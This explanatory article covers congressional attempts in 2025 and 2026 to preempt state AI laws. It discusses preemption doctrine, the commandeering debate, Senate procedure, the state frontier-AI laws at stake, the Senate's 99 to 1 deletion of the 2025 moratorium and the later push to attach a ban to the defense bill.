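# Republican attempts in Congress to stop states from enforcing their AI laws, 2025 to 2026

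## How Congress can stop states from enforcing their AI laws

In September 2026 three US senators, the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, were negotiating a bill on the most capable AI models that would also override state AI laws. According to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the bill would require AI developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and the federal government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. The senators had not published a text, so nobody outside the talks could tell which state laws it would override.

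Since May 2025, Republican leaders in Congress have tried several times to stop states from enforcing their AI laws, but by early December 2026 none of the attempts had become law. Congress has passed no general law on how private companies build or use AI, while states have passed laws on subjects ranging from hiring software to the safety plans of the largest AI companies. Supporters of a federal override argue that differing state laws slow American companies in a race with China. Opponents, including some Republicans, answer that overriding state laws without setting federal rules would remove the only existing rules.

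### How federal law displaces state law

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and requires state judges to follow it even when it conflicts with their state's law. When federal law displaces state law, lawyers call it preemption. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a primer for members of Congress, classifies preemption by how Congress shows its intent.

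Express preemption requires a clause in the federal statute that identifies the state laws it displaces. For example, the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 bars states from enforcing laws related to an airline's prices, routes or services.

Courts can also find that a federal statute preempts state law when it has no clause saying so. Under field preemption, states cannot regulate a subject at all, even with rules that copy the federal ones, because federal regulation of it is so pervasive or the federal interest so dominant. The Supreme Court has applied this doctrine to the registration of foreign nationals, nuclear safety and locomotive equipment. Conflict preemption is narrower and applies where a company cannot obey both laws at once, or where the state law obstructs Congress's goals. In a 2013 case, federal law barred makers of generic drugs from changing the label that the Food and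 Drug Administration had approved, while a state's injury law in effect required them to add warnings to it. The Court held that federal law preempted the state requirement.

Neither of these doctrines provides much basis for blocking state AI laws, because federal law does not regulate AI pervasively and imposes few duties that a state law could contradict. Opponents of the state laws therefore need Congress to enact an express preemption clause, and most of the dispute since 2025 has been over what that clause should cover. A partial exception is the draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released in March 2026. According to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*, it would displace a state law only to the extent that the law conflicts with the draft's own provisions.

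Courts may be less inclined than they once were to read an express preemption clause in the states' favor. The Supreme Court has often presumed that Congress does not mean to displace the states' ordinary powers over health, safety and welfare unless it clearly says so. A 2016 decision suggested that this presumption does not apply to express clauses, and the federal appeals courts have since disagreed about whether it does. Adkins and colleagues warn Congress that a court may still find that the rest of a statute displaces state laws the clause left out.

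### What a drafter has to choose

The largest choice is what, if anything, replaces the state rules. A moratorium bans states from enforcing a class of laws for a fixed number of years, whether or not a federal rule replaces them. The House passed one in May 2025. LawAI, a legal think tank, judged in *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* that the proposal would have all but eliminated state laws aimed at AI and put nothing in their place.

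Ceiling preemption sets a federal rule that states may not exceed. Statutes often do this by barring state requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones, and the Supreme Court reads that phrase literally. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), it held that such a clause preempted California's slaughterhouse rules, even though slaughterhouses could have followed both sets of rules. Floor preemption sets a federal minimum that displaces weaker state laws but allows stronger ones. For example, a state law is not considered inconsistent with the federal law on electronic fund transfers if it gives consumers more protection.

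Drafters must also specify which activity the clause covers. An AI law can bind the developer, the company that builds a model, or the deployer, the business or agency that uses it. A House discussion draft of June 2026 treated the two differently. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that states could still have regulated the use of AI but, for three years, could not have regulated its development, which critics consider the most important part for safety. The two are harder to separate than the draft suggests. A rule that a chatbot must not encourage self-harm governs a product in use, but a company may be able to comply only by training the model differently.

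Most drafts include a savings clause, which lists the state laws exempt from preemption. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), the June 2026 draft left states free to enforce civil rights, labor, copyright and consumer privacy laws, as well as bans on child sexual abuse material. Drafts often also exempt generally applicable laws, such as those on fraud, which cover AI but were not written for it.

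The wording of a preemption clause can determine whether it blocks injury lawsuits as well as state statutes. The Supreme Court generally reads "requirements" to include the duties that judges enforce in injury suits, but in a boating case it read "a law or regulation" to mean only statutes and regulations. A drafter who chooses "requirements" may therefore bar a family's lawsuit against a chatbot company along with the state's statute, perhaps without any member of Congress having debated that effect.

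Congress can also set an expiry date for a ban. The 2025 ban started at ten years and came down to five in the Senate. Tech Policy Press' *House Moratorium on State AI Laws Is Overbroad, Unproductive, and Likely Unconstitutional* compared it with the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which stopped states from imposing certain taxes on the internet, at first for three years. The article called three years a plausible period for learning and ten "virtually forever in AI time". An expiry date may not end a ban, because Congress can renew it. Congress renewed the tax ban repeatedly and eventually made it permanent.

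Congress can also leave state AI laws in place but make federal money conditional on states not enforcing them. The Senate tried this in 2025 through the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42.5 billion fund for internet access that the federal government distributes through the states. AI Frontiers described the Senate's proposal as a threat to withhold billions of dollars from states that chose to regulate AI.

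### One state rule under four kinds of bill

Take an invented rule: a state requires companies that run chatbots to report serious incidents to its attorney general within 15 days.

Under a moratorium on enforcement, a state rule requiring companies to report AI incidents stays in the state's code, but the attorney general cannot enforce it. A company that doesn't report an incident also breaks no federal law unless Congress has created its own reporting duty. Enforcement can resume when the moratorium expires. If Congress instead bans states only from enacting new laws, rules already in force remain enforceable, but other states can no longer adopt them.

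If Congress required companies to report to a federal office within 30 days and made this a ceiling, the state could not enforce its 15-day rule, even though a company could satisfy both by reporting early. A 30-day state rule would have a better chance, since the Supreme Court has allowed parallel state requirements under two statutes with the "in addition to, or different than" wording. It has even let states give injured people a right to damages that federal law does not provide. But a duty to send the report to a second office might itself count as an addition.

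If the federal 30-day rule is a floor, the state's 15-day rule stays in force, and the company reports to the state by day 15 and to the federal office by day 30. If the federal deadline were 72 hours, the state's rule would be weaker than the floor, and the federal rule would displace it.

A funding condition leaves the rule valid, and the company still has to report. The state can keep the rule and forgo some broadband money, or take the money and promise not to enforce the rule. A state with few unconnected homes left might well refuse the money, but a large rural state would find that much harder.

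Whether the rule survives also depends on the other drafting choices. A clause that covers only AI development might not block the rule, because the rule applies to companies that run a chatbot, although a developer that runs its own chatbot would probably argue that the clause does block it. If the savings clause lists consumer protection, the state will argue that requiring incident reports is consumer protection.

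### The constitutional objection to a ban with no federal rule

Both sides agree that Congress can regulate AI companies, but they disagree about whether it can bar states from regulating them without regulating them itself. Both base their arguments on a court case about sports betting.

The Professional and Amateur Sports Protection Act of 1992 barred most states from authorizing gambling on sports, without making the gambling itself a federal crime. New Jersey wanted to allow betting at its casinos and racetracks, so in 2014 it repealed part of its own prohibition, and the sports leagues sued. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the federal ban because Congress had "commandeered" the states. Under the anticommandeering doctrine, Congress may regulate people and companies but may not give orders to state governments. Earlier cases had concerned orders to act,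 such as one requiring state law enforcement officers to run background checks on handgun buyers. The leagues argued that an order *not* to act was different, but Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the Court, called that distinction "empty".

The law's defenders also argued that it was ordinary preemption. The Court replied that a preemption provision must exercise a power that the Constitution gives to Congress, and that the Supremacy Clause is not one, since it only determines which law prevails. The provision must also be best read as regulating private actors, either by restricting them or by giving them a right. The sports betting law gave no one a federal right to take bets and placed no one under a federal prohibition, so it could only be read as an order to the states. The Airline Deregulation Act qualifies as preemption even though its wording is also addressed to the states, because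 the Court reads it as giving airlines a federal right to do business subject only to federal constraints.

The 2025 House text provided that, for ten years, no state "may enforce any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models" or certain related systems. Just Security's *AI Governance Needs Federalism, Not a Federally Imposed Moratorium* argued that this was plainly commandeering, because the text did not even purport to regulate private conduct, and because the airline law was part of a comprehensive federal scheme, whereas AI has no equivalent. If Congress could forbid states to act and call companies' resulting freedom from state law a "federal right", the article added, there would be no difference between preemption and commandeering. It also argued that the ban on commandeering is absolute, so a court would not weigh it against competition with China.

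In *Moratoria After Murphy*, written at Yale Law School, Riggs considers such a ban unwise but constitutional. Riggs argues that the ban's wording proves little, because the Court warned in *Murphy* against being misled by how Congress phrases a preemption clause. The Supreme Court has never struck down an express preemption clause for lack of a federal regulatory scheme, and Congress can create rights without one. The Civil Rights Act of 1866, for example, gave citizens of every race the same right to make contracts but set up no scheme for making them. Riggs also imagines a valid law that sets federal labeling duties for drugs and preempts state ones. If Congress later repealed the duties but kept the preemption clause, it would be hard to see how removing a burden from drug companies could turn the clause into an order to the states.

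The harder question for Riggs is what right a moratorium gives anyone, especially if it blocks only new laws. If California had already forbidden students to write essays with AI when the moratorium began and Montana had not, Montana no longer could, and students in the two states would have different freedoms under the same federal law. Riggs replies that the moratorium gives people a right not to be subject to certain kinds of state law, and that the airline law works the same way, since airlines still have to obey state laws on prostitution although these limit the "services" they can sell. As a precaution, Congress could state the right explicitly by making everyone immune from civil liability under state AI laws passed after a given date.

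Riggs seems to have the stronger argument on one point. The sports betting law made states keep restrictions in place, so it gave no private person more freedom. An AI ban would lift restrictions, and the companies would benefit much as the airlines did. On Riggs's reading, *Murphy* would therefore still forbid laws like the sports betting one, and the distinction that Just Security worries about would not disappear altogether. But neither side cites a Supreme Court decision on a preemption clause that stood entirely alone, and no court has ruled on an AI ban, because Congress has not enacted one. *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) finds persistent pressure in the 2025 debate to centralize authority at the states' expense, so the question may well come back.

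Congress can avoid most of the commandeering problem by putting federal duties on developers in the same bill, as the senators proposed to do in September 2026. It could also regulate private companies directly and exempt activity under state programs that meet federal standards, an approach that the Congressional Research Service's *The Supreme Court Bets Against Commandeering* (2018) describes for sports betting. A funding condition avoids the commandeering objection because the state can refuse the money, but it becomes coercion if the state has no choice but to accept. Epstein Becker Green's *Algorithmic Supremacy* traces this limit to *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012).

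### Sixty votes

All of this assumes that the clause can pass the Senate. Senators may debate most bills without limit, so opponents can filibuster, or prolong debate to prevent a vote. The Senate can limit debate through a procedure called cloture. Sixteen senators sign a petition, the Senate votes on it two days later, and debate moves toward an end only if three-fifths of the whole membership, 60 of 100, vote yes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cloture*. The Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate* explains that opponents can usually filibuster a bill twice, first on the motion to take it up and then on the bill itself.

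Republicans won 53 seats in the Senate that convened in January 2025. A bill that only they support is seven votes short of the 60 it usually needs, and they have not been united on state AI laws. Sponsors can bargain with Democrats, as Thune and Cruz did with Klobuchar. They can also try reconciliation, a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority but excludes most provisions that are not really about the budget. The remaining option is to attach the measure to a must-pass bill, one that Congress expects to pass every year or by a deadline and that often carries unrelated measures. The obvious candidate is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defense policy bill. Alvarez (2025), in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, noted reports that House Republican leaders were considering it in November 2025.

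A must-pass bill is still subject to the Senate's 60-vote rule, but it is harder to vote against. A senator who would block a separate bill on AI preemption may not want to block the year's defense policy bill to stop it, and the AI text may also go unnoticed among hundreds of other provisions. However, the members who most need the defense bill to pass have a strong reason to remove any attachment that might keep it from passing.

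### The state laws at stake

Six state laws come up often in the debate. Three of them cover frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. A company falls into this group if it trains a model using more than 10^26 operations, and the heavier duties also depend on its revenue.

- California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires published safety frameworks, reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days, and protection for whistleblowers.
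- California's AB 2013, also in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post summaries of their training data.
- New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027, requires developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, as The Paypers (2026) set out in *New York RAISE Act*.
- Illinois's SB 315, from January 1, 2027, requires disclosures to the state, 72-hour incident reports and whistleblower protection, and from January 1, 2028 also safety frameworks and yearly independent audits.
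- Colorado's SB 26-189, from January 1, 2027, gives people notice, an explanation, a chance to correct errors, and human review when software helps decide something important about them.
- Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, forbids building or using AI with the intent to encourage self-harm or crime or to discriminate unlawfully, and requires state agencies to tell people when they are dealing with AI.

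The Illinois law, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, is the newest of the frontier laws. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as modeled in significant part on the California and New York laws, with the audits as the notable addition. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) gives the reporting deadline as 72 hours. An earlier text of the bill from the Illinois General Assembly defined a catastrophic risk as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage or loss. The House draft of June 2026 used the same figures. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three states' laws a de facto national standard, since frontier developers will operate in all three states. That weakens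 the complaint about a patchwork of state laws, at least for these three, though a company still has to keep track of two reporting deadlines and Illinois's audits.

Colorado's law replaced a broader 2024 act on "high-risk" AI. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) recounts that legislators had spent two years trying to amend that act. The new law covers technology that, as defined in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), processes personal data and computes outputs such as predictions, rankings or scores, so it can apply to software far simpler than a chatbot. Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 14, 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) cautioned that a pending legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay its start.

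A preemption clause limited to AI development would leave most of Colorado's law intact and affect California, New York and Illinois most. The office of Representative Lori Trahan, the Democrat behind the June 2026 House draft, named California's AB 2013 as one law the draft would displace. A ban worded like the 2025 House text would cover all six laws, including the one in Republican-run Texas.

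## The ten-year ban of 2025 and its 99 to 1 defeat

Republicans began their first attempt in the House, as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a tax and spending bill that contained much of President Trump's domestic program. On May 13, 2025, the House Energy and Commerce Committee advanced its part of the bill, which included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, according to a tracker kept by Tech Policy Press. The full House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Members could not reject the ban without also rejecting the tax cuts, so the vote is poor evidence of what they thought about state AI laws.

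### What the House text covered

The bill that the U.S. House of Representatives passed would have barred state and local governments for ten years, until 2035, from enforcing any law or regulation "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems "entered into interstate commerce". The ban covered existing laws as well as later ones. It was the third part of a section on government computers, and the first two parts gave the Department of Commerce $500 million to replace old systems with commercial AI.

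The committee's original wording had covered any law "regulating" AI, without mentioning interstate commerce. The added reference echoes Congress's constitutional power over trade between the states, and was presumably meant to make the ban easier to defend in court. It would have exempted few laws, because companies sell almost all commercial software across state lines.

The ban defined its terms very broadly. An AI system was any data system, hardware, tool or utility that runs even partly on AI. An automated decision system was any computational process "derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence" that produces a score, classification or recommendation and so materially influences or replaces a human decision. Statistical modeling is far older than anything most people would call AI. Credit scores fit the definition, as do formulas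 that rank job applicants or flag insurance claims for review. Alvarez, writing for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argued that the terms could apply to virtually any computational tool.

Under the main exception, a state law had to meet three conditions to survive:

- Its primary purpose and effect had to be to remove legal obstacles to AI, to help people deploy it, or to streamline procedures such as licensing and zoning in its favor.
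- It could not impose any substantive requirement on AI, such as a rule on design, documentation or civil liability, unless the requirement came from federal law, or from a generally applicable law that treated comparable non-AI systems in the same way.
- Any fee had to be reasonable, based on cost, and the same for AI as for other systems.

The drafters joined these conditions with "and", so a law had to meet both. A state's fraud statute meets the second because it treats AI like any other software, but fails the first because nobody wrote it to promote AI. Read literally, the exception for generally applicable laws protected almost none of them. A state could have argued that a fraud statute does not regulate AI and so needs no exception. A court might well have agreed, but only after litigation. Alvarez pointed out that companies, as well as the federal government, could have brought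 such cases, and expected them to tie up states for years.

A separate exception covered any provision "to the extent that" violating it carries a criminal penalty. The House added this exception between the committee's vote and final passage. It would have protected Utah's H.B. 238, which extends the definition of child sexual abuse material to images made with AI. It would also have preserved the criminal penalties in laws like those in Minnesota and Texas that ban political deepfakes for a period before an election.

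The ban would still have covered nearly every AI rule that states enforce by civil means, including rules on software used in hiring, housing and health care. It would also have covered limits on the states' own conduct, such as New Hampshire and Oregon laws that forbid police to use real-time facial recognition and similar tools on people in public without a warrant. Alvarez noted that a legislature could not have set rules for how the state's judges use AI to draft opinions.

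### Who wanted the ban and who organized against it

Supporters argued that companies should not have to adapt the same product to different rules in each state. "You can't have a patchwork of 50 states," Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, told reporters, as quoted by Fortune (2025). He said that AI crosses state borders and that the Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee and led the effort in the Senate, claimed that state regulation would slow the market's growth.

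Cruz's staff collected endorsements of the ban in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*. The National Association of Manufacturers wanted to avoid state rules that "could stifle innovation". The National Retail Federation wanted Congress to suspend both existing and future state laws, although it granted that there was much to learn from the states already regulating AI. Alvarez traces the ban to requests that large AI developers and their trade groups had sent to the White House, and reports that they then lobbied for it in Congress. Some smaller firms also complained about the cost of following different state laws. Alvarez says their concern may have some basis, but thinks the largest companies had at least as much to gain from the ban.

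Opposition came from both parties, and much of it from the states. In *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, Quinlan (2025) describes protests from state attorneys general and more than 260 state legislators, in which the ban was called "reckless". They objected on practical as well as constitutional grounds. Legislators had introduced over 1,000 AI bills that year, and Congress was proposing to suspend enforcement of the resulting laws without passing any of its own.

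Seventeen Republican governors, including Nebraska's Jim Pillen, also opposed the ban, according to local coverage gathered in Ground News' *Sen. Marsha Blackburn Strips AI Moratorium From Trump's 'Big, Beautiful Bill' Budget*. Their opposition probably mattered more to Republican senators than letters from advocacy groups, since a senator can dismiss a privacy organization more easily than their own state's governor.

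Child-safety, consumer and civil rights groups also opposed the ban, as Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference's Center for Civil Rights and Technology told Quinlan. Families, school districts and states were already suing social media companies over products they considered harmful to children. The United Church of Christ's media justice ministry called on the Senate to strike the ban, according to *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, released by the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats. The Writers Guild of America East, a union of screen and news writers, urged people to call their senators.

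### Fitting the ban into a budget bill

The sponsors used the tax bill because it could pass the Senate without Democratic votes. Under reconciliation, the House and Senate first agree on a budget resolution, which requires committees to draft tax and spending changes that meet set targets. The Senate then considers the combined bill under a time limit on debate, so opponents cannot filibuster it. Before the final vote, senators can force votes on a series of amendments in a long session called a vote-a-rama.

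The Byrd rule limits what a majority can pass through reconciliation. As the Center for American Progress explains, it bars provisions that do not affect the budget or whose effect on it is merely incidental to their policy purpose. Any senator can object to a provision under the rule, and the presiding officer normally follows the advice of the parliamentarian, the Senate's nonpartisan adviser on procedure. Keeping a provision that breaks the rule takes 60 votes, rather than the simple majority that reconciliation otherwise requires.

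A ban on enforcing state laws neither spends federal money nor raises any. The House could pass the ban anyway because it has no Byrd rule, but Moreno had doubted in May that it would get through Senate procedure. The $500 million for government computers did not help much, because states would have been under the ban whether or not the Commerce Department bought any new systems.

Cruz therefore attached the ban to money that states wanted. The version that the Commerce Committee released on June 5 added $500 million for AI infrastructure to BEAD, the federal broadband program. According to Roll Call (2025), only states that paused their AI rules would be eligible. But Alvarez reads that version as a nationwide ban that mentioned broadband only in passing and would have bound even states that refused the money. The committee's version also left out the House's exception for criminal laws.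 TCAI, an advocacy group that follows state AI laws, reported in *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* that on the following Monday nobody could say whether the House's original ban was still in the bill with the new condition.

The parliamentarian raised concerns, and Cruz tied the ban more closely to the grants. By June 23 the parliamentarian had approved a text that, as Axios (2025) reported, called the ban a "temporary pause" rather than a moratorium. MLex's *Reconciliation bill text details changes to planned pause* (2025) reported the same approval, citing a nine-page committee document that Democrats had obtained. After further negotiation, the parliamentarian ruled on Friday, June 27 that a narrower version could stay in the bill, according to News From The States. The ban now had a budgetary effect of its own, since a state's right to federal money depended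 on it. That solved the problem with the Byrd rule but shifted the debate from AI to rural internet access.

### What a state stood to lose

Cruz and the committee's senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell of Washington, disagreed by about $40 billion over how much money was at stake. Cruz said the pause was voluntary and did not touch the existing program, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn’t Target BEAD Funding* (2025). A state that wanted to keep its AI laws would go without a share of the new $500 million. Cantwell calculated in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that the new money was 1.2% of the program's $42.45 billion, and argued that the government could use it to put conditions on the rest.

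The existing money was a sensitive matter because the states already had a claim to it. Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Budget Bill Attempts to Tie BEAD Funds to AI Regulation* (2025) pointed out that the federal government had obligated, or legally committed, the whole $42.45 billion, and that states had begun to spend some of it on administration and training. Cantwell read the bill as letting the Commerce Department's telecommunications office cancel those commitments and attach the AI condition when it reissued the money. Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that lobbies for AI rules, told Axios much the same.

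The last version, which the Congressional Record (2025) prints in full, partly supports each of them. The pause applied only to states that had received some of the new $500 million. A state that took none could have kept enforcing its AI laws, and to that extent Cruz was right that the pause was voluntary. But if a state took any of the new money and then enforced an AI law, the telecommunications office could cancel "grant funds awarded" to it, and the text did not limit those funds to the new money.

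The text reserved $25 million of the $500 million for negotiating bulk discounts on AI equipment and services. If the government had divided the other $475 million equally among the fifty states, each would have received $9.5 million. An equal share of the existing program would be about $850 million. A state that accepted the smaller sum would have put the larger one at risk for as long as the pause lasted, so a state that cared about its AI laws had good reason to refuse.

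Cantwell also feared for the states that refused. The telecommunications office could cancel a grant for "an insufficient level of performance", which the office itself would define in advance. But the text attached the AI condition only to the new money, so the office would apparently have had to include some of that money in the replacement grant for the condition to apply. This would have been an aggressive use of the law, but not obviously impossible. The two senators were still arguing about it on June 30, while the Senate was voting on amendments, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025). The Trump administration later used broadband money to pressure states again, through an executive order.

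### The five-year compromise

If every Democrat voted to remove the ban, only four of the Senate's 53 Republicans had to join them. Axios reported after the vote that some Republicans thought their states had good AI laws, while others disliked the risk to popular internet grants. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, one of the most prominent Republican opponents, objected that the Senate text would undermine state laws on children's online safety and consumer privacy, according to the law blog Inside Privacy.

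On Sunday, June 29, Cruz and Blackburn agreed on a replacement that cut the pause from ten years to five and kept the broadband condition. It also fixed the odd "and" in the House text, so that a law could survive if it either promoted AI or was generally applicable, and no longer had to do both. The amendment listed, as examples of generally applicable laws, those on unfair or deceptive practices, children's online safety, child sexual abuse material, and the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness. It also listed common law, the rules that judges develop in cases such as injury suits. The voice and likeness entry mattered to Blackburn, who had worked to protect Tennessee's musicians from AI imitations.

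But a law on one of the listed subjects was exempt only if it could address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden" while reasonably carrying out its broader purpose. The test in the House text had been whether a law treated AI and comparable software alike. Under the compromise, a law could treat them alike and still fail because complying with it was harder for AI companies. The amendment did not define "undue" or give a baseline for judging whether a burden was disproportionate.

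If a state required every online service used by children to switch off features that encourage compulsive use, a simple message board would have little to change. A video app built around an AI system that picks the next clip might have to rebuild its main product, and its lawyers would call that a disproportionate burden. Apps like that one are the reason for such a law, so the test would have been hardest to pass where the law mattered most.

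A company could also argue that the list did not cover a state law written only for AI chatbots, even one whose whole purpose was to protect children, because the list gave examples of *generally applicable* laws. The House's exception for criminal penalties was still missing. Utah could have defended its statute under the entry on child sexual abuse material, subject to the burden test, but the list had no entry for election deepfakes.

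In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*, Cantwell immediately called the deal "just another giveaway to tech companies" and said it would help Meta and TikTok escape the lawsuits against them. Cruz said it protected both children and creative artists. He had a point about the listed subjects, since the earlier text had not named them. But the burden test removed much of that protection, and opponents focused on it.

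Blackburn abandoned the agreement on Monday evening, about a day after making it. In a statement that MeriTalk published, she thanked Cruz for trying but said the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most". She said it could allow large technology companies to keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives". She wanted Congress to pass the Kids Online Safety Act and a national framework for online privacy before it blocked the states.

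On the Senate floor, Blackburn said that governors, state legislators, attorneys general and some House members had raised concerns, and that the negotiators had not found wording that would satisfy them. She argued that Congress had failed for years to pass laws on privacy and on AI copies of people's voices and faces, while the states had acted.

### The vote

Cruz spoke first when the Senate reached the issue in the early hours of July 1. He said that the compromise had been "set to pass" and that Trump had praised it the night before. He blamed its collapse on outside interests, including the Chinese government, Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California, and the head of a teachers' union. Cruz then withdrew the compromise. He said many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter" and suggested that the Senate use a voice vote to adopt Blackburn's other amendment, which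 would delete the AI section.

Blackburn asked for a roll call, which records each senator's vote, instead of a voice vote, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete the section. Cruz, who had spent a month trying to save the ban, voted to delete it. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote to keep it, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Tillis had been criticizing the wider bill for other reasons, and Democrats had praised him for it on the floor the day before.

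The 99 to 1 margin overstates the Senate's opposition to federal limits on state AI laws, since the 99 included Cruz, who supported such limits. Once Cruz had withdrawn the compromise and recommended deleting the section, the outcome was settled, and a Republican who voted to keep it would have gained nothing and angered a governor or a parents' group. The vote also came during a vote-a-rama, as party leaders tried to finish the bill before July 4. The only text left to vote on was the older version, which had the ten-year pause and lacked Blackburn's exemptions.

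The two senators behind the deletion were also open to national rules, but they objected to suspending state laws while Congress had no replacement. In her statement, Blackburn called for "federally preemptive legislation" on children's safety. Cantwell, who co-sponsored the amendment, welcomed the result in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, partly because it left room to work on "a new federal framework" for AI.

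The Senate was probably much more evenly divided than the 99 to 1 vote indicates. Cruz claimed that the compromise would have passed easily, but as its sponsor he had reason to say so, and the Senate never voted on it. Still, he had been willing to halve the length of the ban to win over Blackburn, which suggests that the outcome depended on a few Republicans.

Alvarez attributes the defeat to the way Cruz's team fitted the ban to the reconciliation rules, and to vague drafting that gave it a wider reach than its sponsors admitted. These two causes explain much of the defeat, but not all of it. Without the Byrd rule, Cruz would not have needed to tie the ban to broadband grants, and senators from rural states would have had one less reason to worry. But the House version had no broadband condition, and it still met resistance from both parties as soon as it reached the Senate. Blackburn said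 she left the deal because of concerns about children and artists, which would have applied to a ban in any bill.

Reconciliation had also been the sponsors' only chance to pass a ban with Republican votes alone. Outside reconciliation, they could drop the broadband condition and write the ban however they liked, but they would need Democratic votes.

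## The attempt to put a ban in the defense bill, autumn 2025

On July 23, 2025, three weeks after the Senate deleted the ten-year ban, the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan that proposed a way to pressure states without new legislation (reprinted in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). The administration recommended that federal agencies consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when awarding AI-related money, and limit funding where state rules might make the money less effective. It also wanted the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone and broadcast networks, to examine whether state AI rules interfered with the commission's work. The administration promised to respect "prudent laws" but did not explain how an agency would tell a prudent law from a "burdensome" one. Quinlan reported that the administration had not carried out the funding threat by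 mid-November.

Cruz returned to legislation on September 10, when he released a framework of five "pillars" for federal AI policy, one of which was to prevent a patchwork of burdensome regulation. The framework would probably have overridden state laws, but according to Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025), Cruz did not say what the federal standard would contain. At a hearing that day, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, argued that differing state laws favor large technology companies because they can afford to comply. But several of those companies soon backed a federal override. Blackburn again defended state laws, this time for protecting copyright.

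The SANDBOX Act was the only part of the framework that Cruz had turned into a bill. A regulatory sandbox lets companies try out products under relaxed rules while officials watch the results. Under Cruz's bill, an AI company could ask the government to waive or modify a federal regulation for two years at a time. It would have to describe the benefits, list the foreseeable risks and explain why the benefits outweighed them. The agency in charge of the regulation would have to identify how consumers would stay protected. The company would report any harmful incidents, and consumers would keep their right to sue for damages. Each year the White House science office would ask Congress to amend or repeal rules that the program had shown to be unnecessary. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer group, told Roll Call that the waivers would be "hall passes" for untested products.

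Cruz's bill would have relaxed federal regulations but would not have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws. On September 16, Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, proposed a temporary moratorium on certain state AI laws in the *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (2025). But House Republican leaders wanted to attach a ban to a bill that Congress was already likely to pass.

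### The week of November 17

On November 17, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise told Punchbowl News that Republican leaders were considering putting the ban in the defense bill for fiscal year 2026. "We're still looking at trying to do that," he said, in an article reprinted in Tech Oversight Project's *ALERT* (2025). Punchbowl's reporters called the idea "a really big lift" because it would need support from some of the members who had removed the summer ban. Late that day Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote "We will block it" and called the measure "a poison pill", an addition that turns likely supporters against a bill.

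By the time Scalise started, the House and the Senate had already passed separate defense bills, and neither overrode state AI laws, as MacKenzie pointed out in *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA* for Americans for Responsible Innovation. Negotiators were already merging the two. Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *It's Back. Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight* that leaders hoped to agree on a text before Thanksgiving on November 27 and hold the final votes in early December. Supporters could either get the ban into the negotiated text or offer it later as a floor amendment. An amendment would have needed its own vote, like the one the ban had lost in July. If the ban were in the negotiated text, members could probably have rejected it only by rejecting the whole defense bill.

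Trump endorsed the effort on Truth Social on Tuesday evening. He called for "one Federal Standard" in place of fifty state regimes, warned that China would otherwise catch up, and told Congress to put the measure in the defense bill "or pass a separate Bill". He also wrote that a standard could protect children and prevent censorship, according to IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*, which noted that he had made no direct public statement during the summer fight. The summer ban had contained no federal standard. Trump was now asking for one, but he did not say what it would require.

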